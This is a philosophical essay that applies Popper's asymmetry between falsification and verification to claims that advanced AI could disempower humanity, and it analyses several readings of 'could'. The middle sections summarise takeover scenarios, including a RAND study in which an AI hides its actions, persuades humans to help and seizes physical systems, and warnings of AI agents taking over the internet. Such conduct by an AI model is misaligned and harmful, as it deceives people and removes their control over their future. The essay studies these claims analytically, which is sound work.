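# The logical form of AI risk claims: what Popper's asymmetry between falsification and verification implies

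## Popper's asymmetry: what observation can decide about "all" and "some"

Karl Popper (1902–1994), an Austrian-born philosopher of science, is best known for arguing that a theory is scientific only if experience could refute it. His idea rests on elementary logic. One observation can refute a statement about all things of a kind, but no number of observations can prove it. The reverse is true of a statement that something of a kind exists, which one observation can prove but no number can refute. Popper called this the asymmetry between falsification and verification.

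The asymmetry matters to the debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence. People who worry about those dangers make claims such as "some advanced AI could disempower humanity" and "if anyone builds superintelligence without solving alignment, everyone dies". Disempowering humanity means causing a lasting loss of humans' ability to decide their own future. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human, and alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its designers or humanity intend. Whether evidence could ever refute or prove these claims about AI depends partly on their logical form, which may be an "all", a "some" or something more complicated. Popper worked out the simple cases in his first book on the philosophy of science, published in German in 1934 and in English in 1959, using ravens, swans and perpetual motion machines as examples.

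### Singular, universal and existential statements

A singular statement, such as "there is a black swan on this pond now", reports that something is the case at a particular place and time. Popper called the singular statements used in tests "basic statements". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives their form as "There is an X at Y". They must concern something observable, so that other people can check them. In symbols, a singular statement contains a name, such as *a* for a particular bird. If S stands for "is a swan" and W for "is white", then S*a* ∧ ¬W*a* means "*a* is a swan and *a* is not white".

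A universal statement is about every thing of a kind, without limit of place or time. "All swans are white" becomes ∀x(Sx → Wx), which reads "for every x, if x is a swan, then x is white". It covers the swans of the remote past and the far future as well as those alive today. Popper contrasted universal statements with ones like "every human being now living on the earth is under eight feet tall", which has the same grammar but concerns a finite list of people. Given enough time, someone could measure them all. Popper therefore classed it with the singular statements, as a very long string of them joined by "and".

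An existential statement is a claim that at least one thing of a kind exists, somewhere and at some time. "There is a non-white swan" is written ∃x(Sx ∧ ¬Wx), meaning that some x is a swan and is not white. This formula also specifies no place or date.

### What one swan decides, and what a million do not

To refute "all swans are white", a critic needs a singular statement that conflicts with it. In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper (1996) gives the example of a black swan, here called *a*, that stood in front of the statue of Empress Elizabeth in the Volksgarten in Vienna between ten and eleven in the morning on 16 May 1934. He made the report up, but the example only needs to show what would follow if it were true.

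1. Suppose that all swans are white: ∀x(Sx → Wx).
2. What holds of everything holds of *a*. So if *a* is a swan, *a* is white: S*a* → W*a*.
3. According to the report, *a* is a swan and is not white: S*a* ∧ ¬W*a*.
4. From S*a* and step 2 it follows that *a* is white, which contradicts the report.

Anyone who accepts the report must therefore give up the supposition. It also follows from the report that there is a non-white swan, ∃x(Sx ∧ ¬Wx). This takes a single step, which is to omit which bird it was and when and where it stood.

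Suppose birdwatchers have examined a million swans and found them all white. These may be the only swans in the world, or there may also be a black swan on a lake nobody has visited. In the first case, "all swans are white" is true and "there is a non-white swan" is false. In the second, the reverse is true. The birdwatchers' records fit both cases equally well, so they can neither prove the universal statement nor refute the existential one. Examining another million swans would not help, because there could still be a black one that nobody has seen.

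The birdwatchers could close the gap by adding "and these are all the swans there are, ever were or ever will be", but that is itself a universal statement, which they would have no better way of proving. Popper pointed out that nobody can search the whole world to establish that something does not exist, never has existed and never will. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* similarly notes that failing to find a unicorn in one place does not show that there is none in another.

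### Laws as prohibitions

Universal and existential statements are negations of each other. To deny that all swans are white is to hold that somewhere there is a swan of another colour, and to deny that there is such a swan is to hold that all of them are white:

¬∀x(Sx → Wx) is equivalent to ∃x(Sx ∧ ¬Wx).

A universal statement can therefore always take the form "there is no such thing as ...". Popper restated laws of nature this way. The law of conservation of energy becomes "there is no perpetual motion machine", and the hypothesis of the elementary electric charge becomes "there is no charge other than a multiple of the elementary charge". He compared laws to prohibitions. An investigator refutes a law by finding, at some definite place, something that the law rules out. An existential statement, by contrast, rules out no observation. "There is a perpetual motion machine" is compatible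 with reports that every workshop ever searched contained none.

Popper conceded that verifying the existence of a perpetual motion machine might require someone to examine each candidate for an indefinite period. The word "perpetual" contains a second "all", because the machine must give out energy at all times without taking any in. An observer can see at a glance that a swan is black, but not that a machine will never stop. One observation therefore verifies a "some" statement only when an observer can settle, at a particular place and time, whether the property is present.

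With that proviso, a table can summarize the basic results. A statement is "verifiable" if at least one conceivable singular statement, or a finite set of them, entails it, and "falsifiable" if at least one conceivable singular statement contradicts it. Neither word implies that anyone has made the observation.

| Form | Example | Verifiable | Falsifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | "This swan is black" | Yes | Yes |
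| Universal | "All swans are white" | No | Yes |
| Existential | "There is a non-white swan" | Yes | No |

Popper calls universal and existential statements "unilaterally decidable" because experience can settle each of them in only one direction. The philosopher Carl Hempel (1945) reached the same classification in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation*, assuming that the world contains infinitely many objects. He added that statements which need both an "all" and a "some", such as "every substance has a solvent", are usually neither verifiable nor falsifiable.

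### Is there really an asymmetry?

The last two rows of the table mirror each other, as Popper recognized. In 1934 he wrote that the purely logical relationships are symmetrical, and that only his criterion of what counts as science produces an asymmetry. In a later note he asked readers not to take the word "only" too seriously. He explained that the asymmetry follows if scientists test their theories against singular statements, because singular statements can refute a universal statement but not prove it, and can prove an existential statement but not refute it.

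Some critics thought the asymmetry was merely verbal. Whoever falsifies a statement verifies its negation, so they argued that every refutation could be redescribed as a verification, and vice versa. Popper accepted the premises but rejected the conclusion. He pointed out that positive and negative numbers also mirror each other in many respects, yet only the positive ones have real square roots. Similarly, universal statements are logically stronger than existential ones. From "all things have the property P" it follows that this particular thing has P, and from that it follows that something has P, but neither inference works in reverse. This strength lets scientists combine a universal statement with facts about a particular case to explain or predict an event. Hardly anything follows from "there is a white swan somewhere". In Popper's view, this is why scientists look for laws and take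 little interest in isolated existence claims.

His answer convincingly explains why universal statements are useful to science, but it doesn't remove the symmetry between universal and existential statements. Saying that "there is a non-white swan" is unfalsifiable is the same as saying that "all swans are white" is unverifiable. So a sceptic who dismisses an existence claim because nothing could ever refute it has not established that no such thing exists anywhere or at any time, since no set of observations could establish that.

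### Unfalsifiable, unscientific, false and meaningless

Popper calls a statement unfalsifiable if no conceivable singular statement contradicts it. Such a statement can still be meaningful and true, although in everyday argument "unfalsifiable" is often an insult meaning something between "untrue" and "nonsense". "There is a non-white swan" is unfalsifiable, for example, but observers have verified it by seeing black swans. A falsifiable statement can also be false, as "All swans are white" is. In Popper's view, theories that physicists have shown to be false, such as Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, could keep their status as scientific hypotheses, because whether a theory is scientific is a separate question from whether it is true. He thought the second question far more important.

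"Unscientific" does come closer to "unfalsifiable", because Popper proposed that a theory belongs to empirical science if and only if it is falsifiable. This was his solution to what philosophers call the problem of demarcation, the search for a line between empirical science and everything else. He offered it as a convention to be judged by its usefulness, and he applied it more to whole theories than to single sentences. An existential statement can therefore count as scientific when it is part of a testable theory. The claim that an element with atomic number 72 exists, for example, was once part of such a theory. Popper called isolated existential statements metaphysical, but he did not mean this as an insult. Atomism, the doctrine that the world consists of atoms and empty space, was metaphysical by his standard for more than two thousand years, because its defenders could always explain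 a failure to detect atoms by saying they were too small. Physicists made it testable when they developed theories that yielded an estimate of the size of a molecule.

The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers active in the 1920s and 1930s, held that a sentence outside logic and mathematics has meaning only if experience could in principle verify it. Many readers thought Popper was proposing the same test of meaning with "falsify" in place of "verify", and he spent decades denying it. He pointed out that the negation of a meaningful statement is also meaningful. But "all ravens are black" is falsifiable, and its negation, "there is a raven that is not black", is not. If falsifiability were the test of meaning, the negation of a meaningful statement would be meaningless, which is absurd. He concluded that his criterion divides meaningful statements into two groups, falsifiable and unfalsifiable.

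Universal statements can also be unfalsifiable if their defenders explain away every counterexample. No act of altruism can refute "all human actions are egotistic", another of Popper's examples, because a believer can always suppose a hidden selfish motive. Similarly, someone shown a black swan may reply that it cannot be a swan, since whiteness is essential to swans. This redefines the word so that no observation can conflict with the theory. Popper's remedy was to demand that anyone who puts forward a theory as empirical specify the conditions under which they would regard it as falsified. The demand is reasonable for "all swans are white", but nobody, however honest, could meet it for an isolated existential statement, because the form of the statement rules it out. A charge of unfalsifiability may therefore refer to a statement's form or to its defender's evasion, and it is a criticism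 of how someone argues only in the second case.

### Hempel's objection

Hempel objected in 1945 that Popper's falsifiability criterion very severely restricts the forms a scientific hypothesis may take, because it excludes every purely existential one. *The Empiricist Criterion of Meaning* (Hempel 1950) then examined complete falsifiability as a test of whether a sentence has empirical meaning at all. "There exists at least one unicorn" would fail. Worse, "everything has the property P" would pass, while its denial, "something lacks the property P", would fail. A philosopher who kept the test would have to give up either the principle that the denial of a true sentence is false and the denial of a false sentence is true, or the equivalence between "not all" and "some are not". Hempel found both options unacceptable, and he raised the matching objection to verifiability.

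Hempel's argument is decisive against falsifiability as a test of meaning, but Popper never held that view, and his own argument about the ravens is nearly the same as Hempel's. The 1945 objection does apply to the view Popper held, that falsifiability is what makes a statement scientific. It seems odd that "all ravens are black" should belong to science while "there is a raven that is not black" does not, since refuting the first statement means proving the second.

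In *Between Analytic and Empirical*, J. W. N. Watkins argued that a statement and its negation are equally meaningful but need not be equally empirical. His test was whether accepting a statement should change what anyone expects to observe. Suppose there is a mermaid in some region, and you can search all of it. The probability that you will see her is 1. If the region is so large that you can search only a random tenth of it, the probability falls to 0.1. It keeps falling as the region grows, and reaches zero when the region has no boundary. The statement "mermaids exist", which names no region, therefore gives an observer no reason to expect anything in particular.

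A bounded existential statement, one limited to a region or period that people can search, does create expectations. Watkins called such statements "circumscribed" and pointed out that ordinary talk of existence is almost always bounded in this way. A woman who cries out that there is a man in her room means that he is there now. If someone thinks coelacanths are extinct and a friend tells him that they exist, the friend means that they are living in the ocean today. A coastguard who telephoned only to report "Ships in distress exist!" would be doing the job badly, because he would have left out where and when. An observer's original report is always bounded, and the unbounded version is a weak consequence of it.

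Watkins also issued a historical challenge. Popper had looked for a free-standing scientific theory of purely existential form and had found only fragments of larger, testable theories. As far as Watkins knew, nobody else had found one either. Hempel had merely asserted that such hypotheses exist, which Watkins called "an unscientific mode of rebuttal".

In the mermaid argument, the probability shrinks to nothing because the searcher has no idea where to look. Someone with reasons for believing in mermaids, such as a theory of their diet, would know which waters to try first. Watkins could rightly reply that these expectations come from the theory, but then his argument applies only to existence claims made in isolation, not to those backed by reasons. His position also remains somewhat odd. After a fisherman has landed a coelacanth, people know by observation that coelacanths exist, yet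 Watkins accepted that he still had to class the unbounded version of that claim as unempirical.

Hempel moved away from sorting single sentences. In remarks added when his 1950 paper was reprinted, he wrote that empirical significance belongs to whole systems of statements, and that it would be better to compare such systems by degree, for example in their explanatory power and in how well evidence confirms them. Popper had also applied his criterion to systems. The three philosophers' remaining dispute was largely about which statements deserve to be called "empirical". They agreed on which forms of statement observation can verify and which it can refute.

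### How firm is a verdict?

The argument about the black swan began with "anyone who accepts the report", but the report could be wrong. The bird in the Volksgarten might have been a white swan covered in soot. Popper held that every singular statement can be tested further, and that testing has no natural end. Investigators stop when they reach a report that is easy to check and that they can agree on, and they accept it for the time being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts his comparison with a jury. The verdict settles what the court will treat as fact, but it may be false, and a higher court can overturn it. Popper also used the image of a building on piles in a swamp. The builders stop driving the piles deeper once they are firm enough to carry the structure, even though they have not reached rock.

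Even when an observation is correct and contradicts a prediction, the fault may lie in an assumption other than the theory being tested. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus was not following the path they expected from Newton's theory. They kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they worked out where the planet had to be, and the discovery of Neptune followed in 1846. They had been wrong about the number of planets, so the path of Uranus did not refute Newton's theory.

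For these reasons Popper distinguished two senses of "falsifiable". A theory is falsifiable in the first sense if it conflicts with some conceivable singular statement, which is a matter of pure logic. It is falsifiable in the second sense if someone could prove it false beyond any possible doubt, and Popper thought that no empirical theory is. He complained that an entire literature rested on confusing the two. Hempel made a parallel distinction for verification. He held that whether a report entails a hypothesis is a matter of logic, while whether scientists should ever rule out withdrawing the report depends on the rules they adopt, and he leaned towards a rule that they never should.

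The asymmetry holds even though observation reports are fallible. If such reports are true, they can refute a universal statement but cannot prove one. The sighting that refutes "all swans are white" also verifies "there is a non-white swan", so any doubt about the sighting weakens both conclusions. Likewise, someone who thinks a report of an AI system's behaviour is too unreliable to refute "no AI system ever does this" cannot also treat it as proof that one has.

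In practice, Popper wanted scientists to give up a successful theory only when they had found a contrary effect that others could reproduce or check, not because of a stray report. His favourite illustration was an experiment by two of Ernest Rutherford's students, Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden, who fired alpha particles at very thin gold leaf. J. J. Thomson's model of the atom spread the positive charge evenly throughout its volume, so the particles should have changed course only slightly, if at all. About one in twenty thousand bounced back, with statistical regularity. Popper noted that even this result did not logically require anyone to abandon Thomson's model, but Rutherford abandoned it and proposed that the atom has a nucleus.

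## What "some advanced AI could disempower humanity" asserts

Like most claims about AI risk, "some advanced AI could disempower humanity" is less simple than "there is a non-white swan". The word "some" means "at least one", as it does in an existential statement. But "could" makes the sentence a possibility statement, which claims that something could happen whether or not it ever does. And "humanity" names one particular species, whereas Popper's existential statements contain no names. Both "could" and "humanity" affect what we can settle by observation.

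### "Will" and "could"

It helps to begin with the prediction that some advanced AI *will* disempower humanity. If A stands for "is an advanced AI" and D for "disempowers humanity", this becomes:

∃x(Ax ∧ Dx)

Here x may be one system or a group, and the disempowerment may happen at any time. The mathematician Alan Turing made such a prediction in 1951. According to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), he expected AI to take control from humans eventually. Denying such a prediction means claiming that no advanced AI will ever disempower humanity, ∀x(Ax → ¬Dx).

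"Could" adds the symbol ◇, meaning "it is possible that", to the front:

◇∃x(Ax ∧ Dx)

"Will" entails "could", because whatever happens must have been possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* calls this the actuality-to-possibility principle. The reverse inference fails, since a house that stands until builders demolish it could still have burned down. So a person can consistently hold that an AI could disempower humanity and that none ever will.

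Popper used the moa, an extinct bird from New Zealand, to show that something can be possible even if it never happens. Suppose moas could live for sixty years in good conditions, but a virus killed every one before the age of fifty. Then "all moas die before the age of fifty" is true, yet a moa could have lived longer. Similarly, "no AI ever disempowers humanity" might turn out to be true only because governments banned the most dangerous systems in time, or because people were lucky. It would not follow that no AI could have done it. One occurrence is enough to verify that something is possible, but no length of time without one can refute it.

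The same encyclopedia entry also raises the harder question of how anyone knows about possibilities that nobody has seen realised. For example, we can perceive where an object is, but not that it could have been somewhere else. The claim that AI could disempower humanity is about a possibility that nobody has seen realised.

### Four readings of "could"

"Could" can refer to at least four kinds of possibility in this debate. The symbol ◇ alone does not show which one the speaker means, so the table uses small letters to distinguish them.

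| Reading | Form | In words | Its denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | ◇ₗ∃x(Ax ∧ Dx) | There is no contradiction in the idea of an AI disempowering humanity | The idea contradicts itself |
| Law-of-nature | ◇ₙ∃x(Ax ∧ Dx) | The laws of nature allow it | No AI could ever do it, whatever anyone built |
| Technology | ◇ₜ∃x(Ax ∧ Dx) | Humans could bring it about by date t | Nothing that humans could build by t would be capable of it |
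| For-all-we-know | ◇ₖ∃x(Ax ∧ Dx) | Nothing we know rules it out | We know that no AI will ever do it |

The logical reading is very weak. A coherent story about an AI taking over is enough to establish it, and no observation of AI systems could contradict it. Someone who denies it must find a contradiction in the idea. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss one possible argument for a contradiction, which they trace to the philosopher David Chalmers. Intelligence may be a bundle of separate abilities, in which case it may make no sense to call a machine more intelligent overall than any human. They answer that a superintelligence could simply be a being that thinks human thoughts a trillion times faster. They add that an AI need not be superintelligent to be dangerous, and their example, in which millions of AIs of roughly human ability run much of the economy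 and many weapons systems, contains no obvious contradiction.

On the law-of-nature reading, "could" means "physically possible", which Popper defined precisely. An event is physically possible if it happens in at least one world that has our laws of nature, though that world's initial conditions, the particular facts about what is where, may differ from ours. The claim could therefore be true even if humans never build such an AI. An AI disempowering humanity in our own world would verify it. Reports of AI systems that tried to take over and failed would not contradict it, because another system might succeed.

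Denying the law-of-nature reading means asserting that no AI could ever disempower humanity, or ¬◇ₙ∃x(Ax ∧ Dx). This is a prohibition of the same form as "there is no perpetual motion machine". What cannot happen does not happen, so the prohibition entails ∀x(Ax → ¬Dx). If some system *a* did disempower humanity, the report A*a* ∧ D*a* would contradict that universal statement and so falsify the prohibition. The denial is therefore falsifiable, although the claim it denies is not. Popper thought that scientists should test a supposed impossibility by trying to bring the event about, but here a successful test would mean that an AI had disempowered humanity.

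The technology reading adds human ability and a date. An occurrence before t would verify it, provided that humans had built the AI. If t passes without an occurrence, the claim is not refuted, because people and machines do not do everything they are able to do. In 1985 the United States and the Soviet Union could have destroyed each other's capitals, but neither did. If 2040 ends and nothing has happened, "some AI will disempower humanity by 2040" is false, but "by 2040 some AI could disempower humanity" may still be true. The denial of the technology reading rules out such an occurrence only until t, and one before then would refute it.

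Often "could" means "might". Someone who says that the train could be late means that nothing they know rules it out. Philosophers call this use epistemic, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* lists "might" and "possible" as other words with such a use. On this reading, if K is everything that the relevant people know, the claim is that K does not entail ¬∃x(Ax ∧ Dx). PhilPapers' *Epistemic Possibility* notes that philosophers disagree about whether the relevant knowledge belongs to one person or to a group. To check the claim, an investigator would have to examine what people know as well as how AI systems behave. If an advanced AI ever did disempower humanity, that would still verify the claim, because nobody can know something false and so nobody could have known beforehand that no advanced AI would.

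A statement such as "Smith knows that no AI will ever disempower humanity" would contradict the for-all-we-know reading if Smith is one of the relevant people. It mentions a particular person, but it is not the kind of singular statement Popper used in tests, because checking it would require first establishing a universal statement. Later discoveries do not refute the claim either. If scientists proved tomorrow that no AI could disempower humanity, people who had said "for all we know, one could" would still have been right when they said it.

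The laws of nature must allow anything humans could bring about, and anything those laws allow must be free of contradiction. The technology reading therefore entails the law-of-nature reading, which in turn entails the logical one. The for-all-we-know reading entails none of the other three. Someone who has not done the division can truthfully say that 1,517 could be prime, even though it equals 37 × 41 and could not have been prime. Likewise, an AI that disempowers humanity may be physically impossible even if nobody can rule it out. Two people who tell each other "you can't rule it out" and "you haven't shown that it's possible" can therefore both be correct, and may not disagree.

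### What people assert and what they deny

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, other prominent AI scientists and the heads of several leading AI companies signed a one-sentence warning. The sentence, which appears in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts this risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. It contains neither "will" nor "could", but a risk exists only if the event could happen, so the signatories are committed to some possibility statement. They must mean more than the logical reading, since the Moon turning into cheese involves no contradiction either, and that doesn't make it a priority. The law-of-nature reading is also too weak, because it covers machines that humans may not be able to build for a million years. The comparison with nuclear war only makes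 sense if the signatories thought that humans might build such an AI within a period that matters to governments, but they named no date, so readers have to supply one.

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, did use "could" in the press release, warning that future AIs "could pose a threat to human existence". A threat may or may not come true, so his sentence contains one possibility inside another. A September 2026 warning by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has the same structure. According to ABC News, he cautioned that, without more work on safeguards, large numbers of AI agents acting together "might be able to take over the internet" within a year, and perhaps within six months. "Might" is most naturally the for-all-we-know "could", and "be able to" is the technological one. If T stands for "takes over the internet", the core of the warning is ◇ₖ◇ₜ∃x(Ax ∧ Tx). A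 year without a takeover would not refute it, because the agents might have had the ability without using it. Even if they never had it, Amodei might have been right that nobody could rule it out.

Other warnings are vaguer. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* publicised a demand to ban the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable. The concerns listed range from "economic displacement and disempowerment" to "even the possibility of human extinction". Because it is paired with economic displacement, "disempowerment" may mean only that many people lose their jobs and influence. "Possibility" could have any of the four readings.

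Many sceptics do not deny that AI could disempower humanity. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who called the idea that AI systems could get out of control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", which is compatible with its being possible. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on a risk council at OpenAI, told Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, that the arguments "just don't really hold water". He could reject every argument for the conclusion without believing that it is impossible.

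The estimates in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) are also mostly about what will happen. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the probability of a catastrophe at 99.99%, and Hinton at 10–20%. The AI scientist Yann LeCun considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton described such estimates, including his own, as wild guesses. All three could accept the same possibility statement. People who disagree about the risk can also agree on some denials. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that existing systems were not capable of causing humanity to lose control. That denies the technology reading when t is the present, and people who expect far more capable systems by 2030 can accept it without changing their minds.

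Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways in which humanity might survive, and only one conflicts with the claim that an AI could disempower humanity. In that story, which they call a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful. They are considering the next few thousand years, so anyone who believes this story denies the technology reading for every date in that period. Someone who thinks superintelligence is physically impossible also denies the law-of-nature reading, at least for that kind of AI. In the other three stories, humans ban the research, powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, or humans reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy it. Someone who believes any of these three can accept that an AI could disempower humanity and deny only that one will.

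In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, describes how his team tested a "could not" claim. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. This is a prohibition, and the team tried to refute it by finding such a scenario. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

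- Launching all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors.
- A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
- A few hundred megatons of certain powerful greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic that humans produce each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

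The team also found that the AI would need to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade humans to help while hiding its actions, and keep going without human support. Vermeer thought it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four capabilities. He concluded that causing extinction would be very hard but not impossible. This is evidence for the "could" claim but doesn't strictly verify it, because the team had no instance to observe. It derived its scenarios from theories about climate and disease, so the result depends on those theories being right. Vermeer still opposes halting AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits. So he doesn't disagree with those who want to halt it about whether AI could cause extinction.

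### Extinction and other kinds of disempowerment

Vermeer's team counted only the death of every human as extinction, not the collapse of civilisation. Cappelen and colleagues distinguish extinction from three other outcomes. In near-extinction, the human population is drastically smaller for thousands of years. In a loss of autonomy, humans can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. In a loss of control, AI systems govern politically but may leave people considerable freedom in their private lives. Cappelen and colleagues do not count a loss of control as a failure to survive, but it would still be disempowerment if it lasted, because humans would no longer decide their collective future.

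Swoboda and colleagues complain that people on both sides use terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" interchangeably, and propose that "existential risk" should mean primarily the risk of extinction. The choice matters because disempowerment does not require extinction. An AI that causes extinction also disempowers humanity, so if extinction is possible, disempowerment is too. But a proof that no AI could cause extinction would not rule out disempowerment.

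*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, Existential Risk Observatory's reply to Vermeer, argues that disempowerment could lead to extinction, because an AI that had taken control would probably keep it and could then take as long as it liked to kill the population, for example by ordering some people to attack others. If this is right, Vermeer's obstacles matter less, because many of them assume that humans are still free to resist or hide. But the argument depends on an AI first gaining that much control, which is disputed.

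### "Humanity" as a name

A strictly existential statement, in Popper's sense, contains only general words, which we can define without a proper name. He noticed that a word like "mammal" can refer either to a group of animals on our planet or to any physical body with a certain structure, wherever it may be. In the debate about AI, "humanity" refers to the species that lives on Earth. A strictly existential version of the claim would be "some AI disempowers the species that built it". An event in a distant galaxy a billion years ago could verify that version, but Hendrycks and Amodei were warning about a danger to humans on Earth.

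The name "humanity" also sets a limit in time, since an AI can disempower humanity only while there are humans. "Some AI will disempower humanity" is therefore a bounded existential statement, with the end of human history as its boundary. If an asteroid killed the last humans, and they had run their own affairs until then, a complete record of human history would contradict the prediction. So the "will" claim is falsifiable in the logical sense, as well as verifiable, although it includes no date. If human history never ends, no complete record can exist, and the prediction can remain unsettled forever.

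The possibility statements do not become falsifiable in this way, because the same complete record would not settle whether some AI could have disempowered humanity. Similarly, the death of the last moa did not settle how long a moa could have lived.

### Who could observe it?

The prediction that an AI will cause human extinction is logically verifiable and falsifiable, but no human could ever complete either task. Popper requires that other people be able to check basic statements, and no human could check a report that the last human had died. If an AI caused human extinction, that report would be true and would verify both the "will" claim and the "could" claim, but nobody would be left to accept it, except perhaps the AI. No human would see the prediction fail either, because it fails only when human history has ended without a takeover. People who discuss the prediction will always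 find that it has not come true yet, whether or not it eventually does.

If AI disempowered humanity without causing extinction, survivors could report that AI systems had taken over the government and were overruling human decisions. But disempowerment has to be lasting, and "lasting", like "perpetual" in "perpetual motion machine", makes a claim about all later times. It means that humans never regain the ability to decide their future. After a hundred years, survivors could verify that AI had ruled for a hundred years, but not that humans would never win back control. The International AI Safety Report, as ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report* describes it, uses a weaker notion of loss of control, which requires only that at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control. Regaining control might be expensive or even impossible. Witnesses could verify that a system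 was out of control long before they could verify that it would stay that way.

Survivors might also disagree about whether they had lost anything. Cappelen and colleagues imagine people who worship the AI that rules them, as some people worship gods today, and do not find their lives nightmarish. An AI that governed by persuasion might leave people convinced they were still making their own decisions. Survivors could settle the question only if the disputants had agreed in advance on an observable criterion, such as AI systems overruling every national government for a century.

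## How a possibility claim can be rejected without being falsified

In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) invented a claim that cannot be refuted but that hardly anyone would believe. The claim is that some Latin poem, if recited in the right way at the right time and place, will immediately summon the Devil, a man-like creature with two small horns and one cloven hoof. A single successful recital would verify the claim, but no number of failed recitals could refute it, because there is always another poem to try, or another way of pronouncing the last one.

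The claim that some advanced AI could disempower humanity is in the same position. Popper's statement also concerns a possibility that may never come about, since it is about what would happen if someone recited the right verse, and perhaps nobody ever will. Popper was nevertheless sure that his statement was false. If his reasons had depended only on its form, they would justify rejecting the AI claim as well.

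Some of Popper's friends among the logical positivists, who counted every verifiable statement as empirical, told him that the statement was empirical but false. He asked how they knew, since no observation contradicts it and, he argued, probability theory if anything supports it. He classed it as metaphysical, which left him free to reject it on grounds other than observation. He did not count its irrefutability in its favour. Determinism, the doctrine that the present state of the world fixes its whole future, is irrefutable, and so is its denial, but they cannot both be true.

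Popper referred readers to another chapter of the book for his grounds. There he discusses a similar statement, that there is a Latin formula that cures all diseases. Nobody can prove that there isn't one, just as alchemists' failure to find the philosopher's stone in almost two thousand years of searching doesn't prove that it doesn't exist. Still, Popper thought it much more reasonable to believe that there is no such Latin formula, because "everything we know about diseases" is evidence against it.

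Doctors learned what they know about diseases largely by observation, so observation does seem to count against the Latin cure, but indirectly. Reports of patients who stayed ill after hearing Latin do not contradict the claim. Together with many other reports, they support general theories about what causes diseases, and those theories imply that no such cure exists.

### Laws that rule things out

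Popper (1959) pointed out in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that a universal statement can contradict an existential one, although no singular statement can. Anyone who accepts the law of conservation of energy must therefore reject the claim that a perpetual motion machine exists.

Physicists accept the law because it has survived tests of its many other consequences, for steam engines, chemical reactions and falling weights. They do not need to search every workshop in the world for a perpetual motion machine, and an engineer can reject a design for one without building it. But the rejection is only as secure as the law, and a working machine would overturn both.

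The devil verse is a less clear-cut case, since no established law specifically rules out summoning devils. Popper's wording requires only that the Devil appear immediately after the recital, so a horned creature arriving by coincidence would satisfy it. People reject the stronger claim that the words would bring him, which conflicts with much well-tested physics and biology about what sound waves can do and where the bodies of living things come from.

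### The black hole that might have swallowed the Earth

Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator at the CERN laboratory, some people feared that it would create a microscopic black hole that would grow and consume the planet. "The collider could destroy the Earth" is a possibility statement, and no number of harmless collisions could refute it. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, rejected it with a series of arguments, most of which start by assuming that the previous one failed.

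1. The collider could make black holes only if space had extra dimensions that made gravity far stronger at tiny distances. Even then, they should vanish almost at once. Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes evaporate, and a basic principle of quantum mechanics is that whatever can decay will. The expected lifetime is about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.
2. Suppose that they are stable after all. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, strike the Earth with collision energies above 100 TeV, compared with 14 TeV at the collider. (A TeV is a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass.) Nature would therefore have been making the same black holes for billions of years. Many would start with an electric charge, which would slow them down as they passed through matter. The Earth would stop charged black holes of up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop heavier ones. Both bodies are still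 here.
3. Suppose that the black holes are stable and also lose their charge, although no known consistent theory has this result. Those made by cosmic rays would then fly straight through the Earth and the Sun, while a slower one from the collider might stay trapped in the Earth. How fast it grew would depend on the distance at which gravity returns to its familiar strength. If that distance is below about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), the black hole would need longer than the natural lifetime of the solar system to do any harm.
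4. If the distance is larger, the Earth might be in danger sooner. But white dwarfs and neutron stars, the extremely dense remains of burnt-out stars, would stop even the uncharged black holes, which would then devour them far faster than they could devour the Earth. In the most extreme scenarios, no white dwarf with about the mass of the Sun would have lasted more than a few thousand years. Astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old. This excludes every distance above about 15 ångströms, so the last two arguments overlap and leave no gap.

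Wherever they were uncertain, Giddings and Mangano chose the most pessimistic assumption, such as the fastest possible black hole growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside a star. They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

In the argument from white dwarfs, let H be the hypothesis that a black hole from the collider could consume the Earth within the solar system's natural lifetime, in the scenarios where the distance exceeds 200 ångströms. Let L be the laws and estimates that describe how such black holes form, slow down and grow, and let W be the observation that old white dwarfs exist. H and L together entail ¬W. Since W is true, H and L cannot both be true, and we reject H because L has much better support. H contradicts no observation by itself and conflicts with W only when combined with L.

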